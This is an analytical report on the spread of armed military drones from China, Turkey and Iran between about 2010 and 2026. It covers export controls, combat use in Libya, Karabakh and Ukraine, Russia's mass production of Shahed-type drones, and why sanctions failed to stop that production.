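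If non-democracies were four times as likely as democracies to seek armed drones but eight times as likely to get them, then, very roughly, those that sought them were twice as likely to succeed. This calculation treats the two published ratios as if they came from one model, so it gives only an order of magnitude. But a difference in success rates would be expected if sellers had changed, and not only buyers' wishes.

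The method can show that the link between regime type and armed drones appeared after 2010, and that the threats in the model do not explain it. It is less able to show that China caused the change, because China entered the market only once and the periods before and after its entry also differed in other ways. In the second period, the Arab uprisings, the rise of Islamic State and the war in Yemen gave several non-democratic governments new reasons to want armed drones, and a decade of American strikes had shown what the weapon could do. A variable for terrorism captures only part of these changes.

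The estimated ratio of eight is also based on only eighteen acquisitions, so a handful of different decisions would have changed it considerably. The "pursued" outcome doesn't measure demand alone either, because a government may start looking for armed drones only after it hears that someone will sell them.

The record of who sold to whom supports the study's explanation better than the regression alone does. Without the 11 states that bought from China, only seven acquisitions remain in nine years. If none of the 11 had found another supplier, ten states would have owned armed drones in 2019 instead of 21. If all of them had, China's entry would not have changed the number. The actual effect lies between these extremes and depends on who else was selling.

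### Would the buyers have found another seller?

The rival explanation is that threatened states wanted armed drones badly enough to get them from somebody. Nigeria is a good example. Boko Haram, the Islamist insurgent group, was killing thousands of people in the north-east in 2014 and 2015. In interviews for E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment*, a Nigerian brigadier-general said that the United States had regarded the insurgency as a local matter and so had not brought in very high technology, and a Nigerian security analyst described the Chinese option as available and free of the scrutiny that came with American drones. In January 2015, a crashed CH-3A revealed that Nigeria had bought the Chinese drone.

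Some evidence suggests that such buyers would have found another supplier. Defense Update reported in 2015 that Turkey and China were both pursuing requests from the UAE, Egypt, Jordan and Nigeria. Three of the four have since appeared in reports of Turkish sales or deployments, though Egypt's case is doubtful. Some states also built their own armed drones. In 2018 Algeria revealed one that it had developed from an Emirati design. Pakistan's Burraq made its first strike in 2015, but it seems to derive from China's CH-3, so it does not count as an alternative to Chinese supply.

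Turkey and Israel probably would not have supplied these states as early as China did. Turkey's own army received its first six Bayraktar TB2s only in March 2016, and Ukraine, one of the first foreign customers, got its first in spring 2019. Israel sold armed drones to very few states and had no diplomatic relations with Saudi Arabia or the UAE at the time. Without China, Iraq would probably have waited about four years longer and Jordan about three, even if each had been first in line for Turkish drones.

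The Gulf states' purchases also suggest that they turned to China because the United States refused to sell them certain weapons, not because they preferred Chinese arms in general. Madhavan notes that Saudi Arabia and the UAE buy few Chinese arms, mainly drones and missiles. Western companies still win most of their other contracts.

Military threats do not explain every sale, either. Kazakhstan was at peace when it got two Wing Loongs in 2017, and Drone Wars UK thinks it bought them for prestige. A state buying for prestige might well not have bought drones if nobody had offered cheap ones.

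China seems to have brought most of these purchases forward by several years and changed which states got armed drones first. It probably had much less effect on which states own them today. The earlier purchases still mattered to people living where the buyers used the drones. By late 2018, Iraq's air force had reported more than 260 strikes on Islamic State with its CH-4s, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE had fought much of the war in Yemen with Chinese drones.

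### Chinese sales after the first wave

China gained the most new customers for its armed drones from orders placed around 2014. Nigeria, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all had Chinese armed drones by the end of 2015, and Egypt and Jordan followed in 2016. New buyers have come more slowly since then. The most likely reason is that few states were at war, had the money for drones and had been refused by the United States, and most of those had already bought. Turkey then began competing for the rest. Poor experience with the aircraft probably also discouraged buyers. The National Interest's *One Nation Is Selling Off Its Chinese Combat Drones* reported that by 2019 Jordan was trying to sell its CH-4Bs.

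Existing customers placed much bigger orders after 2014, so the number of aircraft ordered did not peak that year. Saudi Arabia's 2017 order for Wing Loong IIs was, by some accounts, the largest arms export China had made. In 2018 Pakistan's air force announced that it would build 48 Wing Loong IIs jointly with China, though neither government has said much about the project since.

Newsweek, using SIPRI data, put Chinese drone sales from 2008 to 2018 at 181 aircraft to 13 countries. Based on its percentages, about 40 were sold to the UAE, 35 to Saudi Arabia and 28 to Egypt. The orders in Madhavan's more recent table, also from SIPRI data, add up to about 415 armed drones for 17 countries, two thirds of them for Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt. The table gives no figure for an eighteenth country, Ethiopia. The text of the same study puts China's exports at just over 200, so many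 of the aircraft in the table may never have been delivered.

The newer models are larger. Reports in 2023 named Iraq as the first customer for the CH-5, which can fly for 60 hours, and photographs from January 2026 showed the aircraft at al-Asad air base in western Iraq. Iraq bought it even though a 2019 American military report, summarised in Janes' *US-led coalition says only one Iraqi CH-4 UAV fully operable*, had found nearly all of its older Chinese drones out of action. Saudi Arabia ordered the high-altitude Wing Loong 10B in 2024. Egypt reportedly signed a contract for ten of another Chinese drone in December 2025, with no clear delivery date. Most of these buyers are repeat customers, and several now fly Turkish drones too.

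Most of the recent newcomers are African. Ethiopia used Wing Loongs in the war in Tigray, alongside Turkish and Iranian drones. The Democratic Republic of the Congo agreed to buy nine CH-4s in 2023, soon after the UN relaxed its arms embargo, and received more in May 2024. Its forces have used drones to kill commanders of the Rwandan-backed rebel group M23 and, in February 2026, the group's spokesman. In March 2026, an apparent Congolese drone strike on the city of Goma killed several people, including a French aid worker. Satellite images appear to show Wing Loongs in Sudan. In April 2026, Reuters reported Chinese drones at a base in eastern Libya, where contractors probably fly them.

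## 2019–2026: Turkey becomes the largest seller of armed drones

Qatar ordered six Bayraktar TB2s in 2018, the first export order for the aircraft. Over the next few years Turkey replaced China as the usual supplier to states that had never owned an armed drone. Of the 48 states that flew armed MALE drones in March 2025, 23 got their first from Turkey, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation*. Turkey is a NATO member and, unlike China, a partner in the MTCR. It had earlier tried to buy armed drones from the United States.

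### From refused customer to manufacturer

According to International Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024), Turkey used nearly two dozen unarmed American GNAT 750 drones from 1993 to watch the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had been fighting the Turkish state since 1984. Turkey then wanted armed drones. A US defence source told the Azerbaijani news agency Trend that Congress was reluctant to sell Turkey the Reaper because Turkey kept asking for an armed version. Vann Van Diepen, who helped oversee non-proliferation at the State Department until 2016, told the American newsroom ProPublica that officials feared human rights violations, since Turkey planned to use the drones against Kurdish insurgents.

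Turkey already had reason to make its own weapons, because the United States had imposed a three-year arms embargo after Turkish troops occupied northern Cyprus in 1974. In 2004 the state procurement agency began offering large contracts to private firms. Baykar, until then a maker of car parts, was one of the firms that benefited. *TB2 Bayraktar* (Péria-Peigné 2023), a study for the French think tank Ifri, traces the company's path from a hand-launched observation drone in 2004 to the unarmed TB1, which won a military competition in 2007, and then to the TB2.

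The TB2 first flew in April 2014. In 2015 Selçuk Bayraktar, the founder's son, showed that it could hit a target with a Turkish missile. He married a daughter of President Erdoğan in 2016. Middle East Forum's *The Rise and Rise of Turkish Drone Technology* dates the army's first six aircraft to the end of 2014, while other accounts give March 2016. The earlier batch was probably unarmed, since it came before the missile demonstration.

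The American refusal seems to have sped up this work more than it caused it. Turkish engineers began developing their own drone soon after the GNAT purchase, but armed drones became a focus of the country's arms programme only after Washington refused to supply them, according to RealClearWorld's *Turkey and the Narrative Around Drones* (2021). Turkey then used the TB2 in the conflict that had worried the Americans. Between 2016 and 2019 the authorities announced strikes that had "rendered ineffective" more than 400 people in the mainly Kurdish south-east.

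### Why Turkey can sell it

The TB2 is exempt from the MTCR's strong presumption of denial because its payload is far below the 500 kg threshold, so Turkey can license each sale case by case. The drone carries 150 kg according to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah (2019), and less than 100 kg according to Péria-Peigné. Its range is well above the regime's 300 km threshold, since it could cover about 3,500 km by flying at 130 km/h for 27 hours. ProPublica attributes the exemption to range because the aircraft's data link reaches only 185 miles (298 km), but the regime measures range by how far an aircraft can fly.

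A small payload matters less when the weapons are accurate. The Turkish company Roketsan had developed light laser-guided munitions for helicopters, and it adapted the idea for the TB2. The drone carries four of the resulting munitions, which can destroy a vehicle or a radar.

Turkey also exports the larger Akıncı, for which Baykar advertises a payload of about 1,500 kg, well above the MTCR's Category I threshold. The MTCR leaves export decisions to each partner government, and since 2020 the United States has treated some slow drones of this size as if they were in Category II.

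Western governments had some influence over the TB2 because it used Western parts. Baykar claims that 93% of the components are Turkish, but wreckage from several wars contained an Austrian engine, American electronics and a Canadian camera. Turkey had assured Canada that it would not pass the cameras to third parties. Six months later they appeared on Azerbaijan's TB2s, and in October 2020 Canada suspended the export permits. The Turkish company Aselsan had a replacement in service by the end of 2021. It performed less well, and Péria-Peigné reports that export customers preferred to buy cameras separately to escape the sanctions. The German firm Hensoldt supplied another camera, made by its South African subsidiary with no parts under German export control. In March 2022 Canada promised drone cameras to Ukraine. Turkey's drone exports continued to grow despite the ban.

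### Libya, Karabakh and Ukraine

In 2019 Libya's UN-recognised government in Tripoli was losing ground to Khalifa Haftar, the commander who controls the east. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had supplied Haftar with Chinese Wing Loong drones. Turkey sent the government TB2 drones, pilots, training and electronic-warfare equipment in return for concessions on offshore oil and gas. The TB2s attacked Haftar's supply lines and destroyed Pantsir air-defence vehicles, which the UAE had also supplied. His assault on Tripoli failed in 2020.

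Tripoli's side lost many TB2s in the air and on the ground, and Russia reinforced Haftar's air defences in response. The drones were good enough for a war in which neither side had dense air defences, as long as someone replaced the losses. UN investigators attributed more than 1,000 strikes in the battle for Tripoli to Chinese and Turkish drones. They found that Turkey, the UAE and Jordan had broken the UN arms embargo, but ProPublica reports that the White House took no action against any of them. The investigators also wrote about the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition whose degree of autonomy was later disputed.

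Azerbaijan bought about 20 TB2s shortly before it went to war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh in September 2020. It is one of Turkey's closest allies, so it might have bought them even without the war in Libya. Its forces used radio-controlled civil aircraft as decoys against Armenian air defences, which they attacked with TB2s and Israeli Harop loitering munitions. Once the sky was safer, they used the TB2s mainly against ground forces. Azerbaijan won the war in six weeks.

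The outside world mostly saw the TB2's part in the war, because Azerbaijan's defence ministry released the drone's strike videos every day and showed some on giant screens in Baku. The TB2's contribution is hard to separate from that of the Harop and the decoys. Armenia's air defences did not recover during the six weeks of fighting, so the war is weak evidence of how the TB2 performs against air defences that keep working.

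Poland, a NATO ally, bought 24 TB2 drones in May 2021, and Morocco and Ethiopia obtained them the same year. Turkey's military aviation earnings in Africa rose from $83 million in 2020 to $288 million in 2021, according to figures Péria-Peigné cites. By mid-2022, at least 14 countries owned TB2s and another 16 were trying to buy them, according to ProPublica.

Ukraine had owned TB2s since 2019. Just before Russia invaded in February 2022, CHACR (2022), the British Army's research centre, judged Ukraine's drone force premature and unlikely to halt Russia. The drones did better than that in the first weeks, when they struck Russian columns advancing on several axes with thin support, before Russia had set up its air defences. By 16 March their tally included 24 wheeled vehicles and two fuel trains, according to Jamestown Foundation's *A Dangerous Drone for All Seasons*, which considers supply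 vehicles the sensible target for a defender facing an army with poor logistics. In RUSI's *The cheap Turkish drone making a big impact fighting Putin’s advances*, Jack Watling remarked that such slow aircraft with a large radar signature should have been getting shot down.

Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, credited the TB2's early results to Ukrainian skill and Russian failures. He expected the effect to shrink as Russian air defences improved, and it did. Once Russia had shortened its supply lines and concentrated on the Donbas, Ukraine used its TB2s more sparingly. Where defences were dense, it kept them out of missile range and used their cameras to scout and direct artillery. Aaron Stein, in the Atlantic Council's *The TB2* (2022), inferred the decline partly from the shortage of new strike videos. He also noted that outsiders had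 only ever seen edited successes, so they could not calculate the drone's failure rate. Ukraine's navy still uses TB2s, and one filmed a Russian landing force in September 2025.

Baykar's sales in 2022 were its highest up to then, even though the TB2 achieved less in Ukraine than its admirers had expected. Plakoudas and Sofitis's *Explaining the Bayraktar Paradox* tries to account for this contrast. A Turkish industry representative, referring to the Ukrainian videos, told International Crisis Group that "no fancy PR campaign could have had that impact". The TB2's weakness against a modern army, once Russia's air defences were in order, also mattered little to many buyers. Governments in Mali, Burkina Faso and Nigeria wanted drones to attack insurgents who had few means of shooting them down, and the first weeks in Ukraine were more than enough proof for them.

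### What Turkey competes on

The TB2's most obvious attraction is its price, at least against American drones, since a Reaper costs several times as much. Chinese drones are closer in price. Kuwait ordered 18 TB2s in 2023 for $370 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states*. That is about $20.6 million per aircraft, including everything else in the contract. China's CH-4 sales work out at about $23 million per aircraft on the same basis. Analysts told International Crisis Group that Chinese and Iranian drones were cheaper but less precise and less able to fly long missions at altitude. Turkey seems to have won customers from China more through quality and support than through price.

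Delivery can be fast. Poland received its first batch less than a year after ordering, and by September 2022 Baykar could build more than 200 TB2s a year. Two days after Ethiopia and Turkey signed a military pact, a charter flight left an airstrip that Baykar uses for exports, although nobody has confirmed what was on board. Kuwait waited about two years for its first aircraft, so delivery within months is more typical of urgent orders than ordinary ones.

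Baykar and its Turkish competitors include training with the drones they sell, and they send staff to live in the buyer's country for a year or more. Turkish industry representatives say they share more know-how than other sellers so that customers can fly the drones on their own. The companies also learn how the drones perform in new climates and against new opponents.

Turkey also attaches few conditions to its sales, which *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) lists as a Turkish advantage after short delivery times, low cost and a combat record. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both earlier customers of China, began buying Turkish drones as they repaired relations with Ankara. The UAE reportedly ordered 120 TB2s in 2022.

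Most recently, Turkish drone makers have attracted buyers by offering local production. Saudi Arabia's 2023 order for the Akıncı includes technology transfer and joint manufacture. Baykar agreed in February 2025 to build its TB3 and Akıncı drones in Indonesia, and Janes reports that Indonesia will also receive 12 Kızılelma jet drones from 2028. Egypt has agreements to assemble Turkish drones. Russia attacked Baykar's plant in Ukraine in August 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Washington Offers Baykar to Localize Drone Production in the US*. In May 2026, Baykar and the Emirati arms group Edge agreed to offer each other's products to their customers and to arm the Akıncı with an Emirati guided bomb, according to Binnie (2026), in *Baykar, Edge to integrate Al Tariq guided bomb with Akinci UAV*.

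These deals weaken one source of Turkey's leverage over its customers. Some Turkish drones can fire only guided rockets made by Turkish companies, and buyers depend on Turkey for camera maintenance and frequent updates to the targeting software. A customer that assembles the aircraft and has a second source of bombs is less dependent on Turkey.

### Do exporters sell drones for influence?

The political scientists Michael Boyle and Wojtek Wolfe tried to measure how sellers use such dependence. Their *Diplomatic Drones?* (2026), which the magazine India's World has summarised, uses SIPRI's records of 294 transfers of military drones, armed and unarmed, from 2001 to 2023. Five states accounted for 275 of these transfers. For each transfer, Boyle and Wolfe recorded whether the seller also supplied the buyer with radars, crewed aircraft, electronic-warfare equipment or anti-drone systems at the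 same time or within three years. They also recorded agreements on training, joint operations and joint investment in production in the same period.

One classification, taken from an older SIPRI scheme for the arms trade, divides exporters into three types. Hegemonic exporters sell to gain political influence. They attract buyers with low prices, bundles and long contracts, and try to keep buyers from dragging them into trouble. Industrial exporters want profit and a foothold in the buyer's market, and pay little attention to political risk. Restrictive exporters sell to a few trusted allies, so they have little need to offer incentives.

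| Exporter | Drone transfers, 2001–2023 | Followed by electronic-warfare sales | Followed by joint investment or production | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 101 | 30% | 36% | Industrial |
| United States | 82 | 43% | 2% | Restrictive |
| Turkey | 42 | 83% | 38% | Hegemonic |
| China | 39 | 51% | 15% | Hegemonic |
| Iran | 11 | 36% | 36% | Hegemonic, to a lesser extent |

Turkey stands out for bundling drones with other equipment and training. It sold anti-drone systems to all of its drone customers and made training agreements with nearly a quarter of them, compared with about 2% for the United States and Israel. Almost half of the American transfers went to NATO allies.

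The sellers do not fit their types neatly. Turkey does slightly more joint production than Israel, although joint production is supposed to mark an industrial exporter. The United States, the restrictive seller, followed 60% of its drone transfers with sales of crewed aircraft, a far higher share than any other seller. Iran's classification is based on 11 transfers, and its averages do not differ significantly from the other sellers' on any measure. Boyle and Wolfe ran 35 regressions to test whether particular sellers were linked to particular follow-on deals, controlling for the buyer's military budget and form of government. Eight gave significant results, and chance alone would produce about two, so the sellers do differ, but only in some respects.

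A larger problem is that the data record deals, not motives. A government that buys Turkish drones and then Turkish jammers may be responding to pressure, or it may be a friend of Turkey's that likes the equipment. Boyle and Wolfe acknowledge this and checked whether earlier defence agreements explained the pattern, but their data on those agreements end in 2010, before Turkey had exported any armed drones. They also found training and production deals by searching news reports, which probably undercounts those of secretive sellers such as China and Iran. The evidence that Turkey sells drones as part of a package more often than its competitors do is reasonably firm, but the claim that it does so to dominate its customers is an interpretation.

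Chinese and Turkish sales to Pakistan give an idea of how much influence sellers gain by packaging drones with other equipment and support. China sold Pakistan armed drones from 2011, offered deep price cuts on 48 Wing Loongs in 2018, and added radars, electronic-warfare equipment and joint production. Pakistan depended on China for the missiles its CH-4s fired, which often failed. Dissatisfied, it bought TB2s from Turkey in 2021 and Akıncıs in 2022, at prices close to or below China's. Turkey followed up with electronic-warfare equipment, anti-drone systems, training and joint ventures, and Baykar's chief executive said the company would not sell to India.

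China lost its hold over Pakistan as soon as another seller offered something better. Pakistan now has two suppliers, so neither could easily extract concessions by threatening to cut it off. Competition among exporters limits the influence each gains from a sale.

### Civilian deaths and Ankara's answer

In Ethiopia's air campaign against Tigrayan rebels, a Turkish-made drone struck a camp for displaced people at Dedebit, killing 59, according to ProPublica. The UN counted at least 304 civilian deaths from air strikes in the war between late November 2021 and the end of February 2022, although that figure covers every kind of aircraft. In December 2023, a Nigerian military drone killed at least 85 civilians at a religious gathering. Some unverified reports described the drone as Turkish.

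Some Western defence experts described Turkey's policy to International Crisis Group as "no-questions-asked". Turkish officials replied that the defence ministry reviews every sale with the foreign ministry and the defence industry agency, that Turkey bars exports to countries it expects to break international humanitarian or human rights law, and that its contracts prohibit attacks on civilians. Turkey and Ethiopia both denied the reports of strikes on Ethiopian civilians, but Turkey briefly suspended exports to Ethiopia after American criticism, according to a Turkish official.

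Turkey may have more control over the drones it exports than it admits. A deputy head of its defence industry agency said in 2024 that exported drones carry GPS trackers, and İsmail Demir, a former head of the agency, has described a "kill switch" that would prevent their use against Turkish interests. But when Russia complained about Ukraine's TB2s, Ankara suggested it was not responsible for how buyers used them. If the switch works as Demir described, Turkey could in principle ground a fleet that was killing civilians, though there is no public record that it has done so.

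Selling widely has also put Turkish drones on opposing sides. In August 2026, satellite images showed at least two Akıncıs at an air base Haftar controlled in eastern Libya. Six years earlier, Turkish drones had helped defeat his offensive.

### Sales in 2025 and 2026, and the move into expendable drones

Turkey's defence exports more than tripled between 2021 and 2025, to $10 billion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Turkish defense exports triple to $10 billion fueled by drone sales*. They reached $5.79 billion in the first seven months of 2026, 26% more than in the same months of 2025, according to official figures in Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s defense exports reach record $5.79B in first 7 months of 2026*. In 2025, drones brought in $2.1 billion, and rockets, missiles and smart munitions $3.7 billion.

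Baykar (2026) claims $2.2 billion in exports for 2025, slightly more than the trade minister's total for all Turkish drones, so the two figures must use different definitions. The company says it has contracts with 36 countries for the TB2, 16 for the Akıncı and 37 altogether. If so, at least 15 countries have bought both, usually starting with the TB2. Baykar says it accounted for a third of Turkey's defence exports in 2023 and a quarter in 2024. Its figures for 2025 imply a little over a fifth, because its exports are growing more slowly than those of other Turkish arms makers.

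Some of that growth may come from single-use drones. Skydagger, a company founded in 2024, has delivered 75,000 "kamikaze" drones to more than 30 countries, according to *Türk şirketten 30'dan fazla ülkeye dron ihracatı başarısı* (Yıldırım, 2026), an article for Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency. The article names no buyers or contracts, and the figure appears to come from the company. Baykar, by comparison, had built just over 500 TB2s by the end of 2023.

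Skydagger showed its products in November 2026 at an arms fair in Bamako that Mali's defence ministry organised with a Turkish company. They included a small attack drone that a pilot flies by video, with a range of 10 km, and a fixed-wing model that can reach 70 km and stay up for more than 45 minutes, which makes it closer to a loitering munition. The fixed-wing model had only just entered mass production, so most of the 75,000 were probably the smaller kind. The article mentions a radio link that resists jamming but no automatic targeting. Skydagger is also working to set up factories in five countries, which would extend the local production that Baykar offers for large drones to cheap expendable ones.

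## 2020–2026: Iran supplies drones, designs and factories despite sanctions

China and Turkey mostly sell finished drones to governments. Iran also supplies drones to armed groups and sanctioned governments, sometimes for free, and often includes parts, drawings and training so that recipients can build their own. Its main drone export is the Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone.

Iran is a minor arms exporter by military value. It ranked 25th in 2021–25, with 0.3% of the world's arms exports, according to SIPRI figures in Defaiya's *SIPRI* (2026). Russia received 73% of Iran's exports, Venezuela 17% and the Houthis, the movement that controls north-western Yemen, 9%, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel has surpassed UK as 7th-largest global arms exporter, report shows*.

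The ranking is very different by number of aircraft. Iran exported 6,800 military drones in 2022–25, against 7,592 from the United States and 381 from Turkey, according to Δημητράτος's *SIPRI* (2026), an article on a Greek defence news site. Turkey's drones went to 28 countries, while 99% of Iran's went to Russia. The count includes loitering munitions and one-way attack drones but excludes commercial models and the small drones that pilots fly by video.

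Lamson (2026) explains in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* that decades of embargoes kept Iran from buying modern combat aircraft, and that it focused on missiles and drones to offset the stronger conventional forces of Israel and the United States. Iran also arms groups that fight those two countries, which serves the same purpose and lets it deny involvement in the attacks. Russia paid Iran and, according to American officials in 2023, also gave it an unprecedented level of military and technical support.

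### Armed groups and friendly governments

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists three armed groups that received Iranian single-use drones: Lebanon's Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Hezbollah flew an Iranian-supplied drone over northern Israel as early as 2004. In October 2024 one of its attack drones killed four soldiers at an Israeli training base.

The Houthis assemble many of their drones in Yemen. In 2017 Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined a Houthi model and found that its design and construction matched Iran's Ababil. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* dates the first use of Shahed-type drones to Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia in 2019. The Houthis claimed the most damaging attack of that year, on the Abqaiq oil plant, but UN investigators thought it unlikely that they had launched it.

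SIPRI counts only about 70 Iranian drones going to all recipients other than Russia in 2022–25. The Houthis alone fired hundreds at ships and at Israel after October 2023. Smuggled parts and local assembly would explain most of the difference, so export counts probably understate how far Iranian drones have spread.

Ethiopia obtained the Mohajer-6, a reusable armed drone that entered Iranian service in 2019, and Ethiopian forces had reportedly used it in Tigray by late 2021. Iran was one of Ethiopia's several suppliers. In January 2026 Ethiopia also displayed a Russian armed drone, apparently the first of its type that Russia had exported, according to Drone Wars UK.

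Sudan's army, which has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023, restored relations with Iran that October. In January 2024 the paramilitaries displayed the wreckage of a Mohajer-6 drone, and satellite images showed one at an army air base near Khartoum. This is good evidence that the army had the aircraft, but it does not show how many the army received or on what terms. SIPRI also reports that Iran supplied Sudanese forces with armoured vehicles and transport aircraft.

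Iran's most senior military officer opened a factory in Tajikistan in May 2022 to make the Ababil-2, a small drone. Neighbouring Kyrgyzstan had received Turkish TB2 drones five months earlier. That September, fighting broke out on the two countries' disputed border the day after the Kyrgyz president attended the opening of a TB2 base. Little is public about the Tajik factory's output, so its importance is hard to judge. The factory had a precedent in Venezuela, where President Hugo Chávez presented a small surveillance drone in 2012 that local workers had assembled with Iranian help.

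### Russia: from shipments to mass production

Russia received its first Shahed-131s and Shahed-136s in mid-August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine. On 13 September Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage of a Shahed-136 near Kupiansk with its Russian name, "Geran-2", painted on it. On 26 October President Zelensky said that Russia had used about 400 of the drones, The Kyiv Independent reported. He had said earlier that Russia might have ordered as many as 2,400. Iran denied supplying any.

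About two months after the first wreckage appeared, a Russian delegation went to Iran to settle a $1.75 billion deal to produce the drone in Russia. The site was the Alabuga special economic zone near Yelabuga in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 km from Ukraine. Two large buildings already under construction there became the factory. Iran provided advisers, training, production equipment and the first components.

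According to CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, Iran had delivered 600 complete drones by July 2023, and the factory had assembled another 300 using airframes made on site. The plan was for about 6,000 drones by August 2025, and Russia was to make the airframes and major components for about 4,000 of them. The price of the deal works out to roughly $290,000 for each of the 6,000 drones, many times the usual estimates of production cost, but it also covered technology and equipment. SIPRI's figure for Iranian exports to Russia is close to the planned total plus the first shipments, so it may include drones that Russia built under the contract.

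Production soon exceeded the plan. In September 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), a Washington research group, estimated that Alabuga could supply another 4,700 drones by September 2025 if foreign components kept arriving. From May 2025 Russia was launching about 5,000 Shahed-type drones a month, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October*. Even allowing for decoys and a second factory, in Izhevsk, the estimate was much too low.

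Ukrainian data on launches give the most continuous record:

| Month | Shahed-type drones launched | Of which strike drones |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 3,065 |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 4,335 |

The December figures come from Anokhin (2026), *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. The April figures come from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*, which calls April a new peak. CSIS put the hit rate at 15–20% in autumn 2025. If that rate applied to all 5,000 monthly launches, 750 to 1,000 drones a month reached a target.

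Estimates of Russia's drone production vary. Reports that CSIS cites put output at the Yelabuga factory above 5,500 drones a month in 2026, though that number may include decoys. Ukraine puts Russia's capacity at 36,000 Gerans a year, or 3,000 a month, according to Meduza's *Documents from Russia’s state nuclear corporation show plans to expand output* (2026). Russia launched more than 3,000 strike drones in April, so it was either using up stocks that month or making more than Ukraine thought.

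Satellite images cannot establish the production rate, but they show that the drone complex has expanded steadily, from two unfinished buildings in 2021 to as many as 116. It has housing for around 20,000 workers. In May 2026 the Russian authorities approved another production line, due in 2027, that would make enough carbon fibre for 28,000 airframes a year.

### How far Russia has changed the drone

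Until 2026 Russia kept the Iranian airframe and replaced most of what was inside it. The Izhevsk version replaced the Iranian engine with Chinese copies of the same German design, and the Iranian navigation equipment and warhead with Russian ones. The factories tested changes in combat and kept the useful ones. On 15 October 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran whose satellite receiver had been installed a week earlier.

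Ukrainian defences prompted many of the changes. Ukraine's interception rate rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% that May, and jamming accounted for much of its later success. Russia responded with receivers that were harder to jam, introducing several generations in 2025 alone. But in early 2026 a Ukrainian air force official claimed that electronic warfare still stopped nearly half the drones in some attacks.

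A larger change came in mid-2025, when Russia began fitting the drones with radios that relay signals between them. An operator in Russia could now watch live video from a Geran deep inside Ukraine and redirect it to a different target. The original could not follow a moving vehicle or change course after launch. A Geran with a video link therefore works more like a loitering munition, and a person has more control over its final target. Some also carry computers for image recognition.

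Russia then switched to jet engines because Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones had become good at catching the slower models. The jet version was also originally Iranian. The table combines CSIS's account with speeds from The Kyiv Independent.

| Model | First seen in Ukraine | Airframe | Engine | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 (Shahed-136) | September 2022 | Iranian | Piston | About 240 km/h |
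| Geran-3 (based on the Shahed-238) | Iranian-made version by January 2024 | Iranian | Jet | About 480 km/h |
| Geran-4 | 2026 | Strengthened version of the Iranian shape | Jet | About 500 km/h |
| Geran-5 | January 2026 | Similar to a cruise missile | Jet | 500–600 km/h |

The Geran-3 flew too fast for its old airframe to manoeuvre safely, and Russia had stopped making it by August 2026. *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence said that month that Russia was building about 3,000 Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month. That equals Ukraine's estimate for Gerans of all kinds, so the two figures may be a single estimate described in two ways. SIPRI's researchers see a wider trend in which better guidance, engines and payloads are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles.

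### Why sanctions did not stop it

UN limits on Iranian arms exports changed four times between 2016 and 2025, mostly because of Security Council Resolution 2231. The resolution, passed in 2015 to put the nuclear agreement with Iran into effect, replaced a full ban with restrictions that expired in stages.

| Period | General UN limit on Iranian drone exports |
|---|---|
| March 2007 – January 2016 | Ban on all arms exports |
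| January 2016 – October 2020 | Any arms export needs Security Council approval |
| October 2020 – October 2023 | Only goods on a list based on the MTCR's need approval, including drones with a range of 300 km or more |
| October 2023 – September 2025 | None |
| Since September 2025 | The 2007 ban again, which Iran, Russia and China reject |

Separate embargoes on the Houthis and on armed groups in Lebanon applied throughout this period, but Iran supplied both. The lapse of the general limits therefore made little difference to armed groups.

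The expiry of the UN restrictions in October 2023 only partly explains Russia's drone trade with Iran, because the first shipments and the factory deal came in 2022, when exports of long-range drones still needed the Security Council's approval. Britain, France, Germany and the United States argued that Iran had broken the Council's resolution. Iran and Russia replied that the rule covered only goods that could help deliver nuclear weapons, and Russia opposed a UN investigation. As a permanent member of the Council, Russia could veto any penalty for its own purchases. The expiry removed the Western governments' legal argument, but the factory was already running by then. When the ban returned two years later, it applied to Iran's exports but not to drones made in Russia.

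National sanctions were hard to enforce because the drones used ordinary commercial parts. In January 2023 CNN reported on a Ukrainian assessment of 52 components from a captured Shahed-136. Forty appeared to come from 13 American companies, and the rest from firms in Canada, Switzerland, Japan, Taiwan and China. Chips like these are also used in consumer and industrial goods, and they can pass through several distributors before anyone checks their intended use. In 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security found that nearly all the electronics Alabuga needed for navigation and anti-jamming modules still came from abroad.

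Sanctions on a single supplier did not help much either. The United States and the European Union both sanctioned the Iranian company that made the Shahed's engine, but Russia bought Chinese copies of the same German engine. Canada's ban on camera exports left Turkey with a worse camera for a while, but the Shahed needs no part that specialised. It does need parts in large numbers, and the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research group, judged that Russia could not keep up its production without Chinese components, according to Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*. That makes China's government better placed than any Western government to slow production.

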